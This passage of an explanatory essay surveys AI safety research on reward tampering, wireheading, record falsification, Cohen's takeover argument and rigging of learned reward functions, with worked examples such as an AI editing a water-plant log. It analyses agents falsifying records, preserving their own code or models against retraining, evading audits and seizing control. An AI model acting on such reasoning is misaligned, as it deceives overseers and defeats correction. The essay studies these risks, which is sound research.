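# Incentives created when an AI's objective depends on past events or records

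## Objectives, past events and records

An AI system's objective can depend on the past. A company might score a delivery robot on whether yesterday's parcels arrived, or instruct an assistant to follow the plan a manager wrote last week. By the time the system acts, it can't change what happened to the parcels or what the manager wrote, but it may be able to alter the delivery log or the paper the plan is written on.

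AI safety research and decision theory are both relevant to what an AI will do when its objective depends on past events or records. AI safety researchers use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, have argued since the 1960s over whether anyone should choose an act because it is a sign that something good has already happened, a practice its critics call "managing the news".

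### Agents and what they maximise

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in terms that much of the formal work shares. The agent alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation from its environment, for a fixed number of steps. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations up to step m, written a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₘoₘ. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action for every possible history. A reward function assigns a number to each complete history. The agent's objective, also called its utility function, is the quantity designers build or train it to maximise, which here is the expected reward.

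A history contains only the agent's actions and observations, so an objective defined over histories can depend on an event in the world only through the observations that event produced. Other models let reward depend directly on the state of the world, and must then account for the difference between that state and what the agent observes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Tampering here means changing the reward function or its inputs so that the observed reward rises without the agent doing the intended task.

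### Events and records

An event is something that happened in the world, whether or not anything recorded it. A record is a log, measurement, message or memory that contains information about an event and still exists when the agent acts.

Mason, in *A Non-Idealised Account of Records*, argues that a record is a present state that correlates robustly with a past event, meaning that the correlation survives the many irrelevant disturbances any physical object undergoes. Footprints in mud survive these disturbances because there are several prints, and a fragment of one, such as a heel or the outline of some toes, is enough to identify it. A large enough later interaction can still disrupt, replace or destroy the correlation. Mason has natural wear and physical noise in mind, but an agent with a motive could also cause such an interaction. The account also suggests why a log with many independent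 copies is harder to falsify than a single file, since an agent would have to change most of the copies in the same way.

*The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation* (Fernandes) describes the ordinary view that causes, at least around here, come before their effects. On that view, an agent cannot change a past event, but it may be able to change a record that will be read later. Suppose a pump fails at nine o'clock, an agent acts at ten, and an auditor reads the pump's log at eleven to score the agent. The agent cannot affect the failure or what the log contained at half past nine, but with write access it can change what the log will contain at eleven.

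### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the point with an envelope that holds a reward function. They consider three instructions that differ only in when and how the reward function gets into the envelope.

If an agent must maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can find out what that person wrote, but nothing it does now can affect what they wrote then. If it must instead maximise the reward that the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write in a reward that is very easy to earn, and then earn it.

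The remaining instruction, which also concerns the coming hour, is to maximise the reward that would have ended up in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so, because that message gives no evidence of what the envelope would have held without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues call the hour-old reward and the hypothetical one uninfluenceable, meaning that facts outside the agent's control determine the objective, and the agent can only learn them.

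The proviso they attach to the hour-old reward, that the agent properly obeys the instruction, matters because the paper is still in the envelope. If the designers compute the score by opening the envelope at the end of the day, an agent that swaps the paper will still collect the easy reward. The designers meant to refer to an event, the writing an hour ago, but their implementation refers to a record, the paper as it stands at the end of the day. They have therefore built the editable version of the instruction by accident.

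The hypothetical reward avoids that trap because the message that would have existed is not written down anywhere. But someone must choose a default policy, such as doing nothing, and the agent must then work out what history that policy would have produced and which reward function would have resulted.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows which parts of a decision problem can affect which others. A square marks a decision, a diamond marks the score that the agent maximises, and a circle marks anything else. Solid arrows show cause and effect. A dotted arrow into a square shows information that the agent has when it decides.

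*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fitter. Both the recommendation and the user's physical activity affect fitness. Physical activity also affects the step count on a fitness tracker, which is all the system observes. The diagram has no arrow from the recommendation to physical activity, so if it is right, the system cannot change how active the user is, even if more activity would improve its score.

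In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a general test for problems with a single decision. Influencing an item X in the diagram can be a means to a higher score only if a directed path, following the arrows, runs from the decision D through X to the score U. The agent must therefore be able to control X, and X must be worth controlling. The paper's example is a system that chooses posts to show a user in order to get clicks. Controlling the opinions the user held beforehand would be valuable because they affect clicks, but the choice of posts comes too late to change them. Controlling the opinions the user forms after reading the posts is both valuable and possible.

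A past event E corresponds to those earlier opinions, and its record R corresponds to the later ones. Suppose an agent has write access to R. If an auditor computes the agent's score U from the record, the arrows run E → R → U, and the agent's decision D also has an arrow into R. The agent can then influence its score through the path D → R → U, so falsifying the record may raise the score. If the score instead depends on the event itself, the arrow into U comes from E. No path leads from D to E, and R no longer has an arrow into U, so falsifying the record does not raise the score.

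The record may still give that agent useful information. An agent working for the hour-old reward in the envelope, for instance, does better if it can read the paper. Everitt and colleagues, in the reward-tampering paper, point out that if an item can affect the score only through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the item is to make it more informative. On that analysis, the agent would rather restore a smudged message than forge a new one.

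If the diagram has no directed path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. A directed path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow from X to Y means that Y *can* depend on X, and the actual dependence may be zero. When there is a path, the theorem guarantees that *some* assignment of numbers to the diagram would create the incentive. The diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

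Even the negative result holds only if the diagram is accurate. A designer who believes that a log is write-protected will leave out the arrow from D to R. If the agent can get around the protection, the missing arrow does not rule out an incentive to alter the log.

### Two rules of choice

The directed-path test also assumes that an agent cares about a past event only to the extent that it can cause or prevent that event. Philosophers have debated this assumption for decades. It is consistent with causal decision theory (CDT), which holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. It conflicts with evidential decision theory (EDT), which holds that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had done.

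Let K stand for one complete way that the facts outside the agent's influence might be. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the device to David Lewis, who called these K's dependency hypotheses, and reports Brian Skyrms's reading of them as the factors which lie beyond our influence when we decide and which matter causally to how our acts turn out. Past events are the plainest examples. Let P(K) be the agent's probability for K, P(K|a) its probability for K given that it does act a, and u(a,K) the value of doing a when K holds. The sums run over every K:

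CDT: value of a = Σ P(K) · u(a,K)

EDT: value of a = Σ P(K|a) · u(a,K)

The formulas differ in one term. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, explains the difference using the news value of an act, which is how well satisfied you would expect your desires to be if you learned only that you had done it. The state of the world is split into a part K that the act cannot affect and a part C that it can. Learning that you did act a changes both the probability of C given K and the probability of K. The first change reflects what the act brings about, and the second reflects what it merely indicates. EDT includes both changes. CDT includes only the first, which is already part of u(a,K), and uses P(K) instead of P(K|a).

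The two rules give the same answer whenever the act gives no evidence about K, but they can give different answers when it does. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) includes an example borrowed from earlier writers. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them unwell. Someone hands you a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant and cannot infect you, so CDT favours petting it. But infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so petting is evidence that you were infected in the past, and EDT favours not petting it.

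MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent the disagreement with causal graphs. An agent that follows CDT evaluates an act as if the decision had been set from outside, which removes every arrow leading into it. An agent that follows EDT keeps those arrows and treats the decision as an observed fact, so the decision is evidence about its causes and about anything else those causes produced. A path that starts by going backwards along an arrow into the decision is called a backdoor path. The test from *Agent Incentives* ignores these paths because it considers only directed paths from the decision to the event, but they can change which act an EDT agent ranks highest. When the test finds that an agent has no incentive regarding the past, that finding therefore assumes the agent reasons causally.

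### A worked example

Suppose an AI runs a water plant and assigns a probability of 0.7 to last year's water having been clean. The plant's log is currently accurate, but the AI cannot read it before deciding whether to overwrite it with the word "clean". Overwriting always works and carries a penalty of 1. Assume for now that the AI's choice is no evidence about last year's water.

If the operators give the AI a reward of 100 when the log reads "clean", leaving the log alone is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Editing it guarantees the reward and is worth 100 − 1 = 99. If they instead give the reward when the water *was* clean, leaving the log alone is still worth 70, but editing it is worth 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × (−1) = 69, because editing subtracts 1 without changing whether the AI gets the reward.

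| Act | Paid 100 if the log reads "clean" | Paid 100 if the water was clean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the log alone | 70 | 70 |
| Edit the log | 99 | 69 |

Editing the log can be the AI's better option even if the edit might fail. If the edit succeeded only with probability q, and the AI otherwise received nothing, editing would be worth 100q − 1, which is more than 70 whenever q is above 0.71.

CDT and EDT agree on all four figures if the choice is no evidence about the water, but that assumption could easily be false. The same program may have run the plant last year, and a program disposed to cut corners might both neglect the filters and falsify the log. Editing the log would then be evidence that the water was not clean, and some other act might be evidence that it was. When the payment depends on the event, the EDT value of any act is 100 × P(clean|a) minus what the act costs. EDT therefore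 favors an act that costs 1 if the probability of clean water given that act is more than one percentage point higher than it is given the alternative. Under CDT the probability stays at 0.7 for every act on the list, so no act is worth paying for because of what it indicates about the water.

There are four views on cases like this. The first is that agents capable enough to falsify the records they are scored on will do so, because that is often the easiest way to get a high score. The second is that the past is a safe basis for an objective because nobody can change what has already happened. Evidentialists hold that an agent may reasonably choose acts for what they indicate about the past, even though the acts don't cause it. Causalists hold that an agent should treat the past as fixed and consider only the effects of what it does now, which still allows it to edit a log if its score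 depends on that log.

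## The view that agents will falsify the records they are scored on

A program can score an agent only on information about the world, such as a camera image, a sensor reading or a log entry. A capable enough agent may be able to interfere with the camera, sensor or log, and could then raise its score either by doing the task or by controlling what is recorded. The instruction to maximise its score gives it no reason to prefer doing the task.

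*Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that receives a reward signal from a button when there is an apricot on a plate. The designers mean putting a real apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to get the signal. A more capable AI could instead change how the button affects its inputs, or take control of the channel that carries the signal. The scores themselves are also records. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning theory puts the source of reward outside the agent's environment, but a general-purpose agent would act in the same world as the computer memory that stores its rewards.

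### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* what different kinds of agent would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program d for the box. The environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

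The agents are idealised. Each one considers every computable environment that fits its history and takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much computation that needs. They differ in what they count as utility and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, between 0 and 1, that each observation contains | Sets the reward to 1 |
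| Goal-seeking | A single payoff when its observations satisfy a fixed goal, worth more the sooner it comes | Produces observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of its own observations that it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments its history will have ruled out by some distant step | Does not use it consistently |

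Let p be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p × 1. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, because reward cannot exceed 1 even in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box once p is above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work only raises the confidence the agent needs, and Ring and Orseau assume that an agent that has explored enough can become as confident as necessary.

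The goal-seeking agent compares how long it would take to forge a successful sequence of observations with how long the real task would take. If forging takes three steps and the real task takes ten, the agent will use the box when p is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits this result to cases where the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot already predict its environment. Designers also have little use for such an agent, because they usually want an AI to do a job such as delivering parcels or running a water plant, rather than seek out whatever it finds most surprising.

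Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. They also found that, among the agents that use the delusion box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they observe, so they lose accurate information about the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace only the reward, so it keeps an accurate view of the world while collecting a false score.

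They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative program takes the same action forever and reports nothing. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is already at the maximum, and only a change to the agent itself could lower it.

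Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it with a function that turns the inner reward, which the agent would get if nothing interfered, into the reward it observes. The function returns its input unchanged when there is no interference, and returns the same number for every input when the agent is in a fully deluded state. The AI at the water plant makes the second kind of change when it overwrites the log, because the operators then give it the same reward whatever the original entry was.

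### Tampering with the input to a reward function

Ring and Orseau's box gives an agent complete control over its inputs. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, give a more general model in which an agent may have only partial control. They separate rewriting the reward function from feeding it false information, which they call RF-input tampering. Leaving out the parameters of the reward function, the model is:

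Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ)

In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, Oₜ is the observation, Aₜ is the agent's action and Rₜ is the reward. Θₜ is the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world. An agent can raise its reward honestly by changing the world so that the observation improves (A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂). It can also tamper by changing how the world appears (A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂). Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an incentive to tamper, because a path in a diagram does not guarantee an incentive.

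Some changes to Θ are harmless. Designers wouldn't object to a robot turning its head, even though this changes the relationship between the room and its camera image. Tampering therefore means pushing Θ outside the range the designers intended. The definition has to refer to features that matter to the task, because a camera with a photograph taped over its lens still accurately shows what is in front of it. Similarly, an AI tampers with a log if it changes a test result, but not if it reformats the dates.

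One example is a small grid containing a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent can push objects by walking into them, and the designers want the diamond in the goal area. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens. Another special square adds fake rocks. The fake objects move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, which doesn't require touching the real diamond.

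In this grid, the agent and the reward function share the same observations, which weakens the incentive to falsify them. The agent needs accurate observations to choose its later actions well, which the diagram shows as a path from the observation through the next action to a later reward. Covering the lens raises the count of diamonds but makes it harder for the agent to see where to walk. If the reward function has a separate source of information, the agent can falsify that source without losing anything it needs, so the incentive is stronger.

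Logs are often at risk of falsification because an AI can alter them without losing information it needs. For example, an auditor may score a water plant from a file that the AI never consults when it sets the pumps. Even if the AI needs the file, it could keep an accurate private copy and falsify the official one.

### Rewards that read the whole history

One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has done and observed, not just from the latest observation. Such a history-based reward function can detect that the agent visited the square that produces fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prove (Claim 7) that if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. Their proof uses a function that rewards the agent only for as long as its history matches that policy. In the grid, this function would reward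 the agent only for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping.

This guarantee has almost no practical value, as Everitt and colleagues recognise. A designer who can write down the right sequence of actions could program the agent to carry it out without a reward. Designers want a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, and Claim 7 gives no method for writing one. The operators of the water plant could withhold the reward whenever the history contains an edit to the log, but they would still have to anticipate every other way of getting a false entry into it, such as persuading an employee to type one or contaminating the sample before the sensor measures it.

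The model also assumes that the history is accurate. On a real machine, the history is another file, and an agent that can edit it can remove evidence of its other edits. Basing the reward on the whole history therefore helps only if the agent has less access to the record of its actions than to the record that originally determined its score. This approach also does not stop the agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function has no effect once it is replaced.

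### Rewards computed from beliefs

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes scoring an agent on its own model of the world. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight, though he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He evaluates this belief rather than anything he can currently see or hear. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his picture of them less accurate.

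The formal version has two steps. From its history h, the agent first infers the most probable program q that could have produced its observations. It then calculates utility over the hidden states that this program goes through:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h,q) · u(h,z)

The sum is over every possible history z of the environment's internal states. Since z includes past states as well as present ones, such an objective can depend on a past event. At the water plant, its value could be 100 times the probability the AI assigns to last year's water having been clean.

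The AI then loses 1 by editing the log and gains nothing, as when the operators reward the event itself. Hibbard's method infers the model from the AI's actions as well as its observations, so in an accurate model the AI's own edit explains the new entry, and the probability of clean water stays at 0.7.

Hibbard argues from two examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. He also points out that the agent learns its model after the designers have written the utility function, so they have to describe what they care about in advance and hope that the description matches some structure in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

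Everitt and colleagues examined what happens when an agent's predictive model changes. Two models can store the same belief as different numbers. One might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from one model to the other, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

An agent that takes this into account when it plans may have an incentive to preserve its current model (Claim 8), possibly by resisting further training. If the agent instead plans as though its current model will choose all of its future actions, it has no incentive to influence later models (Claim 9). Both claims require a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions.

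Claim 9 offers a solution to input tampering only if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. If the function misclassifies some beliefs, the agent may be able to raise its score by coming to hold them. The remedy therefore replaces the problem of protecting a camera or a log with that of interpreting a learned model. This is some progress, because the kind of agent Claim 9 describes has no reason to change what its beliefs mean while the designers are learning to interpret them.

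The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. In the grid they can, because the agent can clear the fake pictures and see the real diamond again, so tracking the diamond's true position helps a model predict future observations. But if a log was the only remaining trace of last year's water quality and someone has already overwritten it, no future observation will depend on whether the water was clean. Training a model only on prediction would then not reward it for representing the answer.

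In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen, a researcher on advanced reinforcement-learning agents, rejects the remedy, arguing that it works only in a known environment and would need designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand. That seems too strong, since Hibbard's agent learns its model and Everitt and colleagues discuss unknown environments. Cohen's other work raises the more serious difficulty that a learned model may contain more than one candidate for what the designers meant.

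### When the signal looks like the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from what it observes can never separate a message from what the message is about. If people send it a large reward to indicate that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

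Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both what Cohen calls the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which reward equals the number that reaches the camera.

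The agent can test which model is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the machinery passes on whatever the camera picks up. The distal model then fails to predict the reward, and an agent that maximises reward has learned to control the camera's view. The designers wanted an objective that depends on an event (the state of the world that the box measures), but the agent has learned one that depends on a record of that event.

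One response is to cover the camera during training and tell the agent, perhaps by pressing a button, that these rewards don't count. Cohen points out that this changes the proximal model only slightly, to the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees *as long as nobody presses the button*, which still fits all the evidence. Cohen acknowledges that enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for an agent to consider.

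Once the agent has settled on the proximal model, it has a reason to protect its control of the camera, much as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent has a reason to protect its code. A pure maximiser would use more resources even if they only raised the probability of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans would take over the world to secure its reward.

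The argument needs six assumptions, and Cohen describes circumstances in which most of them could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from | A narrow system that does its task without having to work out what earns reward |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent designed to expect the worst from unfamiliar plans, or one kept close to imitating people |
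| It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model | A chess program that has never observed anything but chess boards |
| Experiments that separate the two models are possible and cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or one that no longer observes any |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably bring it about | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, with no way of affecting anything outside until the episode ends |
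| An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | A future in which nobody builds an agent that advanced |

The first four assumptions lead to the conclusion that the agent will interfere with its reward, and the last two are about whether it can defeat people who try to stop it. An AI that already has write access to a log can falsify it without defeating anyone, so expecting falsified records requires fewer assumptions than expecting a takeover. Cohen's essay puts the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35%, but that figure combines personal estimates of how often each assumption will fail with guesses about, for example, which governments will ban dangerous agents.

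### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

Cohen and colleagues, like Ring and Orseau, assume an agent that tries to maximise reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training with reward generally produces such an agent. In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which use rewards to adjust a system's behaviour without giving it an explicit model of its environment. The interviewer on Hear This Idea compares the idea to dog breeding. Someone who bred from the best performer in every litter would eventually get dogs that are good at the task, but the dogs would never have learned that any reward was involved. Similarly, an AI that has always earned its reward by running a water plant well might go on doing so, with no tendency to edit the log even when an edit would increase its reward.

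Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. An example is an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. In its first attempts at each game, it has to guess what raises the score, test its guesses, and act on the results. An agent that has learned to do this in games might do the same elsewhere and discover that it can also raise its reward by controlling the signal.

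*when is reward ever the optimization target* makes a related point about the methods Turner discusses. A training method that contains no model of an environment can still produce a system that has one and uses it to get reward. The paper's example is a task in which the better choice occasionally switches. A system trained on it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, can end up with the equivalent of a Bayesian model of the task. After enough failures, the system infers that a switch has probably happened and changes its choice.

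Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, because natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can respond only to what has happened, so it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined situations and correct it much sooner. This makes evolution weaker evidence about advanced AI, but it doesn't establish that training will produce agents that pursue reward. The examples that support Cohen's view show that training can produce such agents, and experiments on trained models are needed to find out how often it does.

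### Detection and short horizons

Even an agent that does pursue reward may leave a log alone if it expects the operators to notice an edit. Cohen says in the interview that an agent that did something visibly bad before securing its position would be shut off, and so lose reward in the long run. At the water plant, editing the log yields 29 more reward than leaving it alone. Suppose the operators would still give the AI this year's reward if they discovered the edit, but would then shut it down, so that it lost future rewards worth 700. Editing would then increase its expected reward only if the chance of discovery was below 29/700, or about 4%. Good auditing can deter a weak agent in this way, but only until the agent can hide its edits.

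Giving the agent a short horizon has nearly the opposite effect. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little to gain from a plan to take over the world, which is why Cohen considers short horizons promising. But it also has little to lose from being shut down tomorrow, so if an edit takes a minute and the score arrives within the hour, it has more reason to falsify the log than an agent that values its future rewards. Cohen accepts that the agent sealed in a room with its operator might similarly manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements, though the damage would stay within the room.

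Cohen's essay also considers an agent that knows it no longer receives reward information. The agent can't test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees, so it maximises an average of the two, weighted by how probable it finds each possibility. With enough resources, it would put a paper marked "1" in front of the camera and guard it, while also working to raise the number on the box. Everitt proposes scoring agents on counterfactual rewards, which are the rewards they would have received under a fixed safe policy. An agent scored this way would maximise a similar average, doing much of what its designers wanted while still falsifying the record.

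## The view that a settled past is a safe basis for an objective

The argument for tying an objective to a settled fact is that an agent has no reason to try to change something it knows it cannot affect, but may have a good reason to find out about it.

Suppose a manager at the water plant decided last week whether the AI should flush the pipes or replace a filter, and recorded the choice in a note. The AI thinks the two jobs are equally likely. It gets 10 points for doing the job the manager chose and none for doing the other. If it guesses, it expects 5 points. If it reads the note first, it loses 1 point but knows which job to do, so it gets 9. If it rewrites the note without reading it, it also loses 1 point and still has to guess what the manager decided, so it expects only 4.

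In this example, the past only determines which job earns the reward, and the AI earns it by doing that job now. If the objective depended only on last year's water, an agent that chooses actions for their effects would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The proposals in this area therefore use settled facts to pick out a reward function, which the agent then maximises in the usual way.

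### Learning a fact and setting one

Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R, given the agent's complete history h. This definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that asks its programmers what they want and one that writes down a reward function of its own and adopts it.

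*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, distinguishes such cases using a coin that someone has tossed but nobody has looked at. The agent will have one reward function if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. Looking at the coin makes the agent certain which applies, but doesn't favour either result on average, because beforehand the agent gives each a probability of one half. If the agent instead turns the coin to heads by hand, it knows in advance which reward function it will "learn".

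Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment, μ, which includes every fact about how the world would respond to whatever the agent might do. Let ξ be the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities for the different environments before it acts, and let η be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The process ρ is uninfluenceable for ξ if there is some η such that, for every R and every h,

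P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over the environments. In words, the agent works out which environment it is in, and the environment determines its reward function. Its own history matters only as evidence.

These facts need not be in the past in the everyday sense, as long as the agent has no control over them. One example is what your mother would answer if you asked her tomorrow. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, showed that any partially observable environment is equivalent, over a finite number of turns, to a deterministic one in which all the uncertainty is about the initial state. The result of a coin toss tomorrow can therefore be modeled as settled at the start.

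*Unriggable* learning is the weaker condition. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the agent might have after history h, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

Averaging two reward functions gives a third, which assigns each history the average of their two scores. The process is unriggable for ξ if, after every partial history h′, the sum over complete histories

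Σ P(h | h′, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may expect to learn a great deal, but no policy lets it push its expected objective in a direction it prefers.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the expected reward function is the average reward function for each environment, weighted by the agent's current probability for that environment, so the agent's policy doesn't affect it. The underlying principle is conservation of expected evidence, meaning that you can't plan to become more confident of a fact, on average, than you already are.

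### Asking a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who must become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent, whose answer is final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. In one of the four environments, BD, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Whether the process is safe depends on what the child believes about the parents.

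| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments are equally likely | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

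If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the child already knows how they disagree, the child learns nothing by asking. The child then chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will ask the mother.

When all four environments are equally likely, each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, however. A child who hears "banker" from the mother must be in BB or BD and becomes certain of banking, so any rule η would have to assign banking to BD with probability 1. A child who hears "doctor" from the father must be in BD or DD and becomes certain of medicine, so η would also have to assign medicine to BD with probability 1. No rule can do both, so in BD there is no fact about the right career until the child picks a parent.

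*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points to a practical weakness in this middle case, which depends on the child happening to think BD and DB exactly equally likely. If the child learns from the mother's diary that she favours banking, only BB and BD remain, each with probability one half. Asking the mother now guarantees the banker's 10, while asking the father is worth 5.5 on average, so the process has become riggable. A diary would not make the process riggable if the parents had agreed on an answer, because whatever the child learned about one of them would apply equally to the other.

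### What an unriggable process still allows

Even without a diary, an agent can do a lot of harm to an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. On heads it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward when its opponent wins, and the agent will swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

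Their Theorem 4 nevertheless shows that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for what the agent will observe and the same average reward function after every history. Because the averages match, the agent's best behaviour is the same under both processes. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with the child who thinks all four environments equally likely. In the illustration, a ghost has already decided on the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The child would see the same answers with the same probabilities, but would now be discovering a prior fact, the ghost's opinion.

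The chess game can be redescribed in a similar way, which shows how little the theorem guarantees. Suppose it is already settled which colour's victory will earn the reward. If the colour is white, the coin lands heads when the agent leaves the rewards alone and tails when it swaps them. If the colour is black, the coin does the reverse. The agent could not distinguish this world from the original by anything it did or saw, and its learning is now uninfluenceable. Its best plan is still to swap, because it will then play against the colour it wants to win. *Learning and manipulating learning* mentions in its summary of results that the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments, and one with a coin that responds to the agent's intentions seems to qualify.

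Uninfluenceable learning guarantees that the agent learns some fact, but not necessarily the one its designers intended. In an example from the same post, an AI tries to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. If the AI asks a guard at random and takes the answer as final, it is learning properly in the formal sense, even though it may have asked the liar. A more careful AI would first establish which guard is truthful and commit to an answer only once it was sure. But if it finds death easier to provide than cake, and suspects that the honest guard will say "cake", it can avoid committing by never becoming sure. It might also use the delay to take control of the honest guard.

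### Accepting less of every reward

More strangely, a riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might end up with. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If there is also a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career follows, asking her is worse by both standards. A banker gets 9 after asking her instead of 10 after asking the father, and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. The child still asks her, because the choice is between 9 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

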